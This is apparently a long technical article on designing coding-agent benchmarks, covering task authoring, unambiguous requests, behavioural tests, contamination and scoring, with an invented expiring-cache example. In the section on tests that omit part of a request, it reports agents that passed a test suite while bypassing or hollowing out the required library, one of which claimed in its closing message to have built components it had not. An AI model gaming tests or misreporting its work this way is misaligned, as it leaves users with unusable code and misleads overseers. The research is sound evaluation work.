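The author then builds the environment, the reference solution and the grader, and confirms that the reference solution scores 100% and the unchanged code scores 0%. Claude Opus 5 attempts the task five times. If it scores zero each time, the author has to investigate, because a broken grader produces the same result as a very hard task. Authors may use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the task or write the reference solution. A senior engineer checks the finished task before release.

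Vrdoljak and colleagues recorded reasons for rejecting 13 submitted tasks. In four cases nobody had tested the reference solution. Three had graders that were weak, broken or based only on opinion, three were too small, two were incomplete and one was impossible. The sample is small, but seven of the 13 rejections concern the reference solution or the grader, so it may be easier to think of a plausible change than to prove that an agent can make it and a program can grade it.

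The procedure allows four routes to a task:

- **Experience with a public project.** The author proposes a change that they have made, or wish someone had made.
- **An old unresolved issue.** The request comes from a problem that users have reported, but the author writes the first solution.
- **A fork.** The author copies a public project, adds unpublished code, and sets a task that builds on that code.
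- **The author's own code base.** The author wrote the code and controls it.

Whichever route they take, authors may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public, or code that belongs to an employer or client. Of the 100 tasks, 98 are new changes to public projects with no added code. One task adds about 250 lines to SQLAlchemy, a database library, and another uses a payments system that its author owns. Starting from unresolved issues partly answers the objection about realism, since real users asked for those changes.

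### Where the difficulty should come from

The median request in ExpertCrowd-SWE is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. In SWE-bench, the mean issue is 195 words long and the mean reference solution changes 32.8 lines. Means and medians are not directly comparable, but the difference in solution size is still large. A short request can be enough for a big change because the agent can learn much of what it needs from the code.

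Vrdoljak and colleagues require that difficulty come from reasoning and never from withheld information. They accept four sources of difficulty:

- The agent has to combine knowledge from several parts of the code.
- The task involves a real trade-off, for example when making something faster costs something that the request says to keep.
- The project follows conventions that nobody wrote down but that a reader can discover.
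- An early decision affects the later steps.

They also rule out four designs. Two make a task unfairly hard, either because a necessary fact appears nowhere in the code base or because only one implementation is acceptable and the request doesn't indicate this. The other two make it too easy, either because a single file gives away the whole answer or because the agent can read the grader or reference solution.

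The difference between a discoverable convention and a withheld fact matters most when writing the request. Specific Labs has a similar rule for Real-SWE. The request must state any behaviour the grader requires unless the agent can reasonably discover it. An author can apply this rule by going through the tests line by line and, for each expected result, finding a sentence in the request or a place in the base commit from which a developer could work it out. If there isn't one, the author should add the missing fact to the request or remove the check.

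Someone has to read the code to judge whether a request is ambiguous because, according to OpenAI, nearby code can often settle what seems unclear in the request. Aggarwal and Hu's models work without the code, so they have to guess which conventions a project follows.

A successful run is weaker evidence that a fact is discoverable. GPT-5.2's success on the Django `edit_only` task doesn't prove the task was fair, because the model apparently recalled the parameter from training. Any convention the task relies on also has to be consistent. If half of a library's functions return `None` for a missing item and the other half raise an error, a new function could reasonably do either.

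Some cases are hard to classify even in new tasks. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a DeepSWE request for a program to accept `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` and write its output to the file after the colon. The request doesn't specify how to handle file names that themselves contain a colon. The reference solution handles them, but many agents' patches do not. *TestJack* attributes this to the request and suggests adding a sentence telling the agent to split the text at the first colon only. No official test checks this case, so the gap doesn't currently lower agents' scores, but it could if somebody strengthened the tests without also changing the request.

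### Which names the request must give

A request should describe the result the user wants and leave the implementation to the agent. The invoicing task that Specific Labs publishes as a sample does this well. It explains which businesses charge which tax and states that an address the tax service refuses "must be reported without stopping the invoice". It names the settings that hold the addresses of the outside services, but not the files to edit.

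Behavioural tests still need some names, because they have to call a function, command or web route. If it already exists, its name is in the code and the request needn't repeat it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), an experiment with 33 tasks, uses requests that name no files, functions or other internal structure. Its hidden tests use only the application's external interface, such as its command line or web routes.

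When the change adds something that outside code will call, the request should name it. For example, one FrontierCode task specifies a new function's name, `LOG_WARNING()`, its return type and the file it belongs in. It also specifies the behaviour: warnings always go to standard error, appear whether or not the user has asked for detailed output, and begin with `warning:`. The agent chooses how to implement the function.

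In the same task, FrontierCode also requires messages of several lines to go through `LOG_WARNING()` as a whole. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Both versions print the same text, but Lu and colleagues reject the agent's because it could break if somebody later changes the function. That is a sensible criterion for a benchmark of code quality, but it would be an overspecified test in one that grades behaviour.

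On its more complex tasks, FrontierCode has a language model adapt the tests to the names the agent chose. The request can then specify less, but the verdict depends on the model adapting the tests correctly. Stating a few public names in the request is simpler.

### An invented example: entries that expire

Suppose a small Python library provides a cache, which keeps values in memory so that a program needn't compute them again. A caller stores a value with `cache.set(key, value)` and reads it with `cache.get(key)`, which returns `None` if the key is missing. `len(cache)` returns the number of entries. The task is to make entries expire after a specified time.

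A vague request might read:

> Cached values stay around forever and go stale. Please add expiry.

A developer could reasonably set one lifetime for the whole cache or let callers choose one for each entry. No single set of tests could call every good solution, so the author would have to pick one design and reject the others.

An over-prescriptive request has the opposite fault:

> In `cache.py`, add a `ttl` parameter to `Cache.set`. Store each entry in `_data` as a tuple of the value and `time.monotonic() + ttl`. Add a private method `_purge_expired()` that deletes expired entries, and call it at the start of `get` and `__len__`.

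This is easy to grade, but the author has already designed the solution, so the agent only has to type it in. The text also doesn't cover entries stored without a `ttl`, which leaves a bug for the agent to notice.

A sound request describes the behaviour and names the one new thing that callers will use:

> Cached values never expire, so callers can get stale data. Callers should be able to set an entry's lifetime in seconds with an optional `ttl` argument, as in `cache.set(key, value, ttl=30)`. After that time, `cache.get(key)` should return `None`, as it does for a missing key, and `len(cache)` should no longer count the entry. Entries stored without a `ttl` should never expire.

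It settles three points on which correct solutions could otherwise differ:

| Question | Answer | A reasonable solution that might fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the new argument called? | `ttl` | One that calls it `expires_in` |
| What does reading an expired entry return? | `None` | One that raises an "entry expired" error |
| Do expired entries count towards the size? | No | One that deletes an expired entry only when somebody reads it |

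The agent can still choose how to store the expiry time, which clock to use, what to call private names, and how to lay out the files. It can delete expired entries in the background, or keep them in memory and leave them out of the count. The tests must not depend on any of these choices.

Some further behaviour follows from the request without being stated. If a caller stores a key with `ttl=30` and then stores it again without a `ttl`, the new entry should never expire, and a test can fairly check this.

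Other behaviour may follow from the code. Suppose every function in the library that takes a number of seconds raises a `ValueError` if the number is negative. A developer who reads the library would treat `ttl=-1` the same way, so a test may expect that error. It would be unfair to require the message "ttl must be positive" unless the request or the existing code points to those words. If nothing in the library shows what a duration of zero means, `ttl=0` could make an entry expire immediately or never. The task author should add a sentence about it to the request or leave it untested.

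### Keeping solutions out of training data

Even a clear request is of little use if the model has already seen the answer, so ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps its solutions unpublished and starts from recent code. Eighty-two of the 100 base commits date from August or September 2026, and the evaluation ran in early October. A recent commit makes it less likely that a model trained on later versions of the project, though most of the code may be much older. The original projects are also monitored for similar changes.

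Vrdoljak and colleagues checked for accidental duplicates by comparing their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets. They matched commits and task identifiers, measured the semantic similarity of the requests and code, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, although a minority of their tasks change the same component as a public task. The search covered public benchmarks but not the models' training data, so it can't rule out that the training data contained similar solutions.

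*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) protects 24 of its 80 coding tasks against memorised patches by rebuilding the public interface of a known library, such as the web framework FastAPI, without copying any of the original code. A memorised patch to FastAPI is then unlikely to fit, though a model trained on code that uses FastAPI may still have an advantage.

*TensorBench* (2026) notes that behavioural grading also reduces the incentive to memorise one standard patch, but that requests, tests and successful solutions can still end up in training data. Comparing passing patches with the reference solution can partly check for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for tasks based on public pull requests and found no sign that agents were copying the reference patches word for word. A model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

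Benchmark makers can also keep some tasks private. ExpertCrowd-SWE publishes 24 tasks and withholds 76, while Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) publishes 50 of its 100. SWE-Bench Pro keeps 858 tasks private to check whether models have overfitted to its public ones. For published tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive text that lets companies find benchmark files and exclude them from training.

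Holding tasks back prevents outsiders from checking them for unfair tests. It also protects the tasks only partly, because when a company hosts its own model, the harness has to send the request and parts of the code to that company's servers, even if the grader and reference solution stay hidden. Vrdoljak and colleagues expect their public tasks to enter training data eventually, and plan to retire them periodically and add new ones.

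## Writing tests that check behaviour

Once the request is clear, the author can start writing the tests. A program is correct if it satisfies the request and leaves existing behaviour intact, and a perfect grader passes every correct program and no others. A false rejection is a correct program that fails the tests, and a false acceptance is an incorrect program that passes them.

Tests consist of assertions, which are single checks such as `assert cache.get("a") is None`. A program belongs to T only if it passes every assertion, so adding one can only shrink T. The author therefore has to look for the two errors in different ways. A single bad assertion is enough to cause a false rejection, so the author can check each assertion separately by asking whether every correct program would pass it. If the answer is always yes, S lies entirely inside T. False acceptances come from missing assertions,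 which the author can find only by comparing the whole set of tests with the request.

Missing assertions seem to be very common. Yao and colleagues looked for incorrect patches among 4,487 that had passed the tests in five benchmarks. For each patch, a language-model agent wrote tests for requirements that the patch seemed to violate and kept the tests that the reference solution passed. Another agent discarded any test that the request did not support. By this measure, 1,545 of the patches (34.4%) were wrong. Language models decided what each request required, so some of these verdicts are probably debatable, but anyone can rerun the test behind each one. Three of the five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, were designed to avoid weak tests.

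In one DeepSWE task, the official tests checked only that one compressed snapshot was shorter than another. An agent's patch shortened the snapshot by cutting off its end, so it was no longer a valid gzip file. A test that decompressed the snapshot and checked its contents would have caught this.

Behavioural tests cannot check some requirements, such as maintainability, however many assertions the author writes. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that tests which observe only a program's outputs cannot distinguish between two programs that behave identically. If only a third of the programs with the right behaviour are also easy to maintain, a program that passes such tests has at most a one-third chance of being both. For a behavioural grader, S must therefore be the set of all programs that behave as requested, including badly written ones.

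### Deciding what the right output is

Anyone writing an assertion has to know what the program should do. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. This is easy for an expired cache entry, which should read as `None`, but much harder for a program that fits a curve to data or lays out a page, because the test's author may not know the right output without running a program that already does the job.

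A test author can get expected values by running the reference solution, but its output mixes what the request requires with choices the developer happened to make. Working from the request alone avoids those choices, but the author may get the expected value wrong. In Yao and colleagues' method, the author uses the request to decide what to test and what result to expect, and the reference solution then has to pass. If it fails, there is a mistake in the test or in the reference solution. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a heuristic that sometimes points to the wrong decision, which is a good reason to use both.

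It matters whether a test's author consults the requirement or the reference implementation first. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement, the code base and a reference implementation, and asked them to write checks for the requirement. The researchers then ran the checks on a correct implementation, a faulty one, and alternatives that differed only in code the requirement didn't constrain. Across 291 tasks, the agents' checks caught the faulty implementation 65% to 82% of the time, but on 15% to 27% of tasks they rejected an implementation that satisfied the requirement. No agent's checks judged every implementation correctly on more than 63% of tasks.

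The agents tended to copy whatever implementation they were shown. When Zhong and colleagues gave them the faulty implementation as the reference, on a subset of 100 tasks, the agents' checks rejected the correct implementation on 12% to 41% of tasks. Human authors may well be less prone to this, but writing down the expected results before opening the reference solution is still safer.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much written requirements improve the tests a model writes. They asked models for small Python functions, such as one that turns `3-5` into the list 3, 4, 5, and had another model write tests. When that model planned its tests from a short request alone, it caught 2 of 30 bugs. Given the full rules in a paragraph, it caught 27, and given a checklist of the rules with one test for each, it caught all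 30. Tests based on the rules never rejected correct code, whereas tests written from only the short request and an instruction to cover edge cases did so 33% of the time.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the rules, and the checklist added a little more. But a benchmark author should not copy the whole setup, because the model that wrote the functions saw only the short request. Grading agents on rules that only the test author has seen would produce the kind of overspecified tests that the audits found.

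### From requirements to assertions and back

The following procedure looks for both kinds of error:

1. List every requirement in the request separately.
2. Write at least one assertion for each, using only the public interface.
3. Trace every assertion back to a sentence in the request or a convention in the existing code.
4. Add regression tests for behaviour that should stay the same.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) splits each task statement into the smallest clauses that make sense alone. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) record four things for each group of requirements: the user's action or input, the expected outcome, the behaviour to preserve, and the public place where a test can observe the result. Recording that place exposes requirements that nobody can check from outside the program.

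*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each test with the requirement it covers. An agent then reviews every assertion for restrictions that the task statement doesn't support, such as exact wording or an incidental order, and replaces them with behavioural checks. The revised tests are then run on the reference solution again, in case the review broke something.

For step 3, the instructions that Aggarwal and Hu gave their models work just as well for a person. The reviewer marks each detail that a test requires as settled by the request, settled by convention, or open. For every open detail, the reviewer then describes a reasonable correct fix that would fail the test, or explains why there isn't one. This is better than asking whether a test looks strict, because the reviewer has to look for a concrete program in S that the test would reject.

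For the expiring cache of the previous section, the list comes out like this:

| Source | Assertion |
|---|---|
| Request: callers can set a lifetime with `ttl` | `cache.set("short", "a", ttl=1)` works |
| Request: after that time, `get` returns `None` | `cache.get("short") is None` |
| Request: `len` no longer counts the entry | `len(cache) == 2`, with two other entries left |
| Request: entries without a `ttl` never expire | `cache.get("forever") == "c"` |
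| Follows from the request: storing a key again replaces its lifetime | `cache.get("a") == 2` after the old lifetime has passed |
| Convention in the library: negative durations raise `ValueError` | `cache.set("a", 1, ttl=-1)` raises it |

The project's existing tests can supply most of the regression tests, but the author has to read them too. For example, an old test might check that the cache's private dictionary contains the bare value. A solution that stores each value with its expiry time would fail without breaking anything for users. Such tests are fine for the project's own developers, who can update them along with the code, but a benchmark should exclude them and any old test that contradicts the request.

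### When an assertion has no source

If step 3 turns up an assertion with no source, the author can either add the requirement to the request or loosen the test, just as when repairing an inherited test.

Even one sentence added to the request makes the task a little easier. Saying what `ttl=0` means, for example, reminds the agent to think about zero, which a careless developer might not do unprompted. One such sentence does little harm, but adding one for every detail in the tests turns the request into the kind of detailed specification that SWE-Bench Pro supplies.

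An author should loosen a test only as much as necessary. If the author deletes the assertion about `ttl=0`, a solution that crashes on zero will pass. The test could instead store the value 1 with `ttl=0` and accept either `None` or 1 when it reads the entry back, which allows both sensible interpretations and still rejects a crash.

The choice should mostly depend on whether users would care about the detail. The name `ttl` belongs in the request because callers have to type it, but the return value in one Django task does not. A user reported that a date-selection widget crashed on an enormous year, and the test requires the widget to return exactly `0-0-0`. Aggarwal and Hu point out that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a fix that did the same would be reasonable but would fail the test. A behavioural test could submit the date through a form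 and check that the form reports an invalid date without crashing.

Sometimes neither repair works. Ye and colleagues reject a task if an assertion depends on a private name and they cannot replace it with a behavioural check.

### Tests for the expiring cache

The most direct way to test the cache is to look at where the reference solution keeps its expiry times:

```python
def test_expiry_is_recorded():
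    cache = Cache()
    cache.set("a", 1, ttl=30)
    assert "a" in cache._expires
```

The leading underscore in `_expires` marks a private name in Python. A solution that stores the expiry time next to the value has no `_expires` table, so it fails this test. The test also passes a program that fills in the table but never reads it, so entries never expire. Google's *Prefer Testing Public APIs Over Implementation-Detail Classes* (2015) warns about both problems: such tests break when somebody reorganises the code, and they give false confidence because the public interface may not work even when the internal part does.

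Another tempting approach is to replace the clock, so that the test doesn't have to wait 30 seconds:

```python
def test_expiry_with_fake_clock(monkeypatch):
    now = 1000.0
    monkeypatch.setattr(time, "monotonic", lambda: now)
    cache = Cache()
    cache.set("a", 1, ttl=30)
    now = 1031.0
    assert cache.get("a") is None
```

This test depends on the implementation, even though it calls only `set` and `get`. It works only if the solution reads the time by calling `time.monotonic()`. If the agent used `time.time()` instead, the test's fake clock has no effect and the entry is still there. Abseil's *Test Doubles* explains that programmers have to design code so that tests can replace a real component with a substitute like this clock. A benchmark author cannot count on that, because the agent writes the code after the author has written the test.

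A similar mistake is to check that `get` calls a clean-up function. *Test state, not interactions* repeats a Google engineering book's advice to check the system's state after calling it, rather than which functions it called.

A sound test uses the cache as a caller would, and waits:

```python
def test_entries_expire():
    cache = Cache()
    cache.set("short", "a", ttl=1)
    cache.set("long", "b", ttl=600)
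    cache.set("forever", "c")
    time.sleep(3)
    assert len(cache) == 2
    assert cache.get("short") is None
    assert cache.get("long") == "b"
    assert cache.get("forever") == "c"
```

The order of the assertions matters. If the test called `get("short")` before `len`, a solution that deletes expired entries only when they are read would delete that entry in time for `len` to return the right count. With `len` first, that solution returns 3 and fails, as it should, because under the request `len` should not count expired entries.

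The test uses the ten-minute entry to check that entries don't disappear too early. It doesn't check for the one-second entry right after `set`, because a slow machine might take more than a second to get that far. The two lifetimes also catch mistakes about units. A solution that treats `ttl` as minutes keeps the one-second entry too long, and one that treats it as milliseconds loses the ten-minute entry too early.

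The author can now try the tests on three quite different correct designs:

| Design | Private table | Fake clock | Sound test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion on read.** Stores each value with its expiry time, using `time.time()`. `get` deletes expired entries and `len` skips them. | Fails | Fails: the real clock hasn't moved | Passes |
| **Background sweep.** Deletes expired entries once a second. | Fails unless it happens to use the name `_expires` | Fails: the sweep hasn't run yet | Passes |
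| **Priority queue.** Sorts entries by expiry time, using `time.monotonic()`, and removes the expired ones at the start of each call. | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The background sweep is barely correct, because an entry can remain for up to a second after its `ttl` expires, and a very strict reader of the request would reject that. The sound test allows a two-second delay, so it accepts this design but rejects one that sweeps once a minute. An author who wants no delay should state that in the request.

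Trying several designs also suggests further tests. A priority queue can go wrong when a caller stores the same key twice, because the old expiry time is still in the queue and may delete the new entry. The sound test would miss this, so the author needs another:

```python
def test_storing_again_replaces_lifetime():
    cache = Cache()
    cache.set("a", 1, ttl=1)
    cache.set("a", 2)
    time.sleep(3)
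    assert cache.get("a") == 2
```

Both tests depend on real time. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid this in ExpertCrowd-SWE, where no verdict may depend on the wall clock, randomness or the network, since any of these can give the same patch different results on different days. To meet that rule, the task author would have to specify a replaceable clock in the cache request, for example `Cache(clock=...)`. The tests would then be instant and repeatable, but the author would have made a design decision for the agent and more or less ruled out the background sweep. Waiting three seconds, with wide margins, seems better here, but it wouldn't be for a task with hundreds of timing tests.

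### Four kinds of behavioural test

All the tests so far are example-based, meaning that the author picks an input and works out the expected output by hand. An assertion such as `cache.get("short") is None` is easy to read and trace back to the request. But example-based tests cover only the inputs the author thought of. Yao and colleagues found a DeepSWE task that required agents to let users assign values to a stepped slice of a list, including a reversed one. The official tests assigned separate lists such as `[50, 30, 10]`. One patch passed them but failed on `a[::-1] = a` because it overwrote the list while still reading from it.

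A property-based test states something that should hold for every input and leaves a program to generate the inputs. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this purpose, the author could write:

```python
@given(st.dictionaries(st.text(), st.integers()))
def test_live_entries_are_readable(entries):
    cache = Cache()
    for key, value in entries.items():
        cache.set(key, value, ttl=600)
    assert all(cache.get(k) == v for k, v in entries.items())
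```

This can catch a solution whose `get` uses `if value:` instead of `if value is not None:`. Python treats 0 as false, so that solution fails to return stored zeros. The earlier tests wouldn't catch the bug because they never store a zero.

It is easy to write a property that requires more than the request does. If the author let Hypothesis choose the lifetimes as well, it would soon try zero, which the request doesn't cover, and any property that included zero would add a requirement. Haeri and Ghelichi saw this happen with a property-based generator, which caught 28 of the 30 bugs but also asserted things that weren't in the specification. The author should restrict the inputs to cases that the request settles, and fix the random seed so that every patch is tested on the same inputs.

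Metamorphic tests avoid the oracle problem by comparing two related runs of the same program. Nobody has to know the right output, only how the two outputs should relate. For the cache, the order in which a caller stores different keys should make no difference to how many survive:

```python
def size_after_wait(lifetimes):
    cache = Cache()
    for key, ttl in lifetimes:
        cache.set(key, 0, ttl=ttl)
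    time.sleep(3)
    return len(cache)

def test_order_does_not_matter():
    pairs = [("short", 1), ("long", 600)]
    assert size_after_wait(pairs) == size_after_wait(pairs[::-1])
```

Suppose a solution keeps its entries in a plain queue and stops cleaning up at the first one that hasn't expired. It passes `test_entries_expire`, which stores the short-lived entry first, but fails this test because cleanup in the reversed run stops at the long-lived entry and never reaches the expired one. However, a program that ignores `ttl` passes this test because it counts two entries in both runs. A metamorphic test can't detect an error that affects both runs equally, so example-based tests are needed too.

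Differential tests run two programs on the same input and compare the results. The cache from the base commit can serve as the second program for everything that the request leaves alone:

```python
def test_calls_without_ttl_are_unchanged():
    old, new = OldCache(), Cache()
    for cache in (old, new):
        cache.set("a", 1)
        cache.set("a", 2)
    for key in ("a", "missing"):
        assert new.get(key) == old.get(key)
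    assert len(new) == len(old)
```

The old cache has no expiry, so it can't be used to check the new feature. The reference solution can, but any difference from it might come from an arbitrary choice by the developer. Yao and colleagues report that in the PatchDiff study, only 28.6% of the examined patches that behaved differently from the reference solution could be confirmed as incorrect, and most of the rest couldn't be judged. A differential test against a reference solution is therefore a good way to find cases worth considering, but it must be traced back to the request, like any other test, before it goes into the grader.

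### Messages, order, data files and snapshots

A few details cause trouble in tests of every kind.

If the request or the library's conventions specify only the type of error, the test should check only the type. For the cache, that means wrapping the call in `with pytest.raises(ValueError):` without checking the message. If the request requires the message to name the offending key, the test can look for the key in the message and ignore the rest.

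If the request doesn't specify an order for a collection of items, the test should ignore order when comparing them. In Python, `sorted(result) == ["a", "b"]` does this. `set(result) == {"a", "b"}` also ignores duplicates, so a solution that returns `a` twice would pass. If the request does specify an order, the test should check it but accept tied items in either order.

**Missing data files.** A developer's pull request may add a sample file that the new tests read. If the benchmark copies over only the test code, every solution without that file fails. The grader should include its own data files and put them where the tests expect them. If the agent is supposed to create the file, the request has to specify its location and format.

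A snapshot test saves a program's complete output and fails if anything in it changes. This is convenient for developers, who can look at the change and approve it, but a benchmark has no one to do that, so a correct solution that puts two HTML attributes in a different order would fail. The test should check only the part of the output that the request concerns.

Tests check behaviour best when they examine what the user sees. In another of Aggarwal and Hu's examples, a user asked for a Django login form to include the `maxlength` attribute again. The original test checked the form's widget for the integer 255. One patch failed because it stored the string `'255'`, as Django's own code does elsewhere, even though it produced the same web page. When Claude changed the test to check for `maxlength="255"` in the rendered field, 22 of 23 previously failing patches passed.

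### When the tests leave out part of the request

A June 2026 experiment in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz) shows how far a solution can drift from a request when no assertion checks one of its requirements. Two agents received a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages, and had to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a different framework. Both ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

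The grader consists of 222 differential tests, which operate the table in a browser and check that each behaviour matches the original. A library displays nothing until an application uses it, so the tests run on a demonstration page. The task required reusable building blocks, but no test checks that the page gets its behaviour from the library.

Ma and colleagues varied the agents' access to the tests, with three runs per agent in each condition. Agents with access could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Afterwards, the researchers inspected four parts of the table (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) to find out whether the demonstration page used the library for each:

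| Condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one part |
|---|---|---|
| No access (c0) | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are an aid and not the goal (c3) | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without that warning and with less guidance (c9) | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

The score of 161 came from an agent that had access and never ran the tests. Every other run with access passed at least 221, and readers can't tell from the scores which of those runs produced a usable library. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, although its closing message listed the library components it had supposedly built. In other runs the library existed but did nothing. Ma and colleagues disabled the resizing code in one such library, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that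 the page used, 12 of the 29 failed.

Access to the tests also affected work that the tests did not cover. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library, along with 10 or 11 test files of their own. None of the six Claude runs with access included that file or any test files of their own, even when the page did use the library.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency not to try out their own work as a user would unless somebody gave them the means. That may be right, but the grader also had a gap. Programs with no library were in T, although the request clearly excluded them. A grader could close the gap by installing the agent's library in a small application of its own. Ma and colleagues did roughly this to score the six runs without access, none of which had built a demonstration page. They had to write a separate adapter for each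 library because each agent had chosen its own interface. A benchmark could avoid that work by naming the main components in the request.

The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is. Most benchmarks hide their tests during the run. In the study's runs with hidden tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. The risk is greater for anyone who lets agents run the grader during the task, or who trains models on its results.

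### Graders that don't come from one solution

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that benchmarks should stop deriving their tests from a single solution. They consider such tests fair only when the request is so specific that the agent effectively has to make the same decisions as the original developer. Real requests are rarely that specific. Developers ask agents to design an interface, upgrade a dependency or choose between architectures, and the reference solution is then one of many good answers.

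Proposed methods include property tests, reference oracles and differential tests against several alternative implementations. If a benchmark keeps a single reference solution, its makers should declare which of the solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental. For an existing benchmark, this declaration is probably the most practical of these ideas, since it involves tracing the tests' assertions back to the request and publishing the result.

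Gorinova and colleagues also want graders to check design, such as whether a patch reuses existing code or duplicates it. *Skeleton Coding* shows that tests of outputs can't do this. Gorinova and colleagues admit that the central problem of specifying in measurable terms what a system should do, without dictating how, remains open.

One of their examples of a better grader is *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. It has to write a new program that behaves the same, in any language and with any internal design.

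Another agent creates the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it prints, which exit code it returns and which files it creates. A new program passes a test if it produces the same observable result. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. Since the original program defines correct behaviour, nobody has to work out the expected outputs, and the agent being tested can discover any of them by running the same command on the original. This largely removes the risk of overspecified tests. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation.

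Weak tests were a bigger concern. An automatic check flagged weak assertions, such as those that checked only the exit code, and the agent had to revise them. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a dummy program that does nothing useful. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without this check and 3.7% of those written with it. The team then deleted every remaining test that the dummy passed.

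They also measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered 79.7% on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. However, many of those projects only have tests for small internal parts. In the 12 projects with a dedicated behavioural test suite, the developers' tests covered slightly more than the generated ones, 66.1% compared with 62.2%. Coverage is also a limited measure, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

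The tests accept very different programs. Half of the submissions used a different language from the original. Among those that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median program had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the original. In these programs, most of the code sat in a few large files, which a reviewer might well object to but the tests can't detect. The tests don't measure speed or memory either, so an extremely slow copy could pass.

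In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. By September, Ye and colleagues had trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model to reach that level on 21.5% of the tasks.

ProgramBench's approach is seriously limited for the benchmarks discussed here because it needs a finished program that already behaves correctly, and no existing program has the behaviour described in a new feature request. It also treats the original program's bugs as correct behaviour.

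Ye and colleagues partly avoid this problem by removing a working feature from a code base and asking the agent to write it again. They run the original code to find the expected results, but their tests check only what the task statement specifies. The removed code is still public, so a model may have seen it during training.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference solution. The agent being tested builds a web service and then modifies it up to 100 times. A program generates each change as structured data, for example "add a numeric field called `balance` to every user", and produces both the agent's instructions and the tests from that data. The tests only send web requests to the service and check the replies, so they work for any programming language or design. But the program can generate only changes from a fixed list of types, such as adding, renaming or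 deleting a field, and many real requests would not fit any such list.

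## Turning test results into a score

The grader has to turn each patch's test passes and failures into a score. SWE-bench gives one point if every test passes and zero otherwise, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit for each part of the task that works. The choice affects how large the differences between agents appear. Both rules score only behaviour, and code that behaves perfectly can still be something no maintainer would want, so some newer benchmarks also grade code quality.

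### All or nothing, or partial credit

An all-or-nothing score is easy to interpret because an agent that scores 60% passed 60 of every 100 tasks. It also suits work that is useless until it is finished. If an agent moves a company's records to a new database but loses one column, the company can't use the result, even if the other 90% of the work is correct.

All-or-nothing scoring gives a patch that meets nine out of ten requirements the same zero as an empty one. This matters more as graders check more requirements. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a strict grader can still give a fairly competent agent a very low score.

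Under partial credit, each requirement has a weight, and a patch's score is the sum of the weights of the requirements it meets. This rewards progress, but it also rewards an agent that does the easy parts and skips the one the user cared about. A nearly complete change can still score almost nothing under either rule. For example, if a patch for the expiring cache works perfectly but calls the new argument `lifetime` instead of `ttl`, every test that uses `ttl` fails.

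### Weights, blockers and gates

Vrdoljak and colleagues combine partial credit with two stricter rules. Each ExpertCrowd-SWE task's author divides the grader into criteria, with a median of ten per task, and marks some of them as blockers. Failing a blocker caps the patch's score. The author can also add gates, such as a requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched. Passing a gate earns no credit, but a patch that fails one scores zero.

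Let *cᵢ* be the patch's score on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. The cap, *κ*, lies between 0 and 1, and each task has its own. The score is then:

- 0, if any gate fails
- min(Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, *κ*), if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, otherwise.

For the expiring cache, an author might choose these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
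|---|---|---|
| `get` returns `None` after the lifetime ends | 0.4 | Pass |
| `len` leaves out expired entries | 0.3 | Pass |
| Storing a key again replaces its old lifetime (blocker, cap 0.6) | 0.3 | Fail |

The last criterion is a sensible blocker because a cache that discards fresh data may be worse than one that never expires anything. The patch scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which the cap lowers to 0.6. All-or-nothing grading would give it zero. If the patch had also failed the `len` criterion, it would have scored 0.4 and the cap would have made no difference, because caps only affect patches that do well on everything else.

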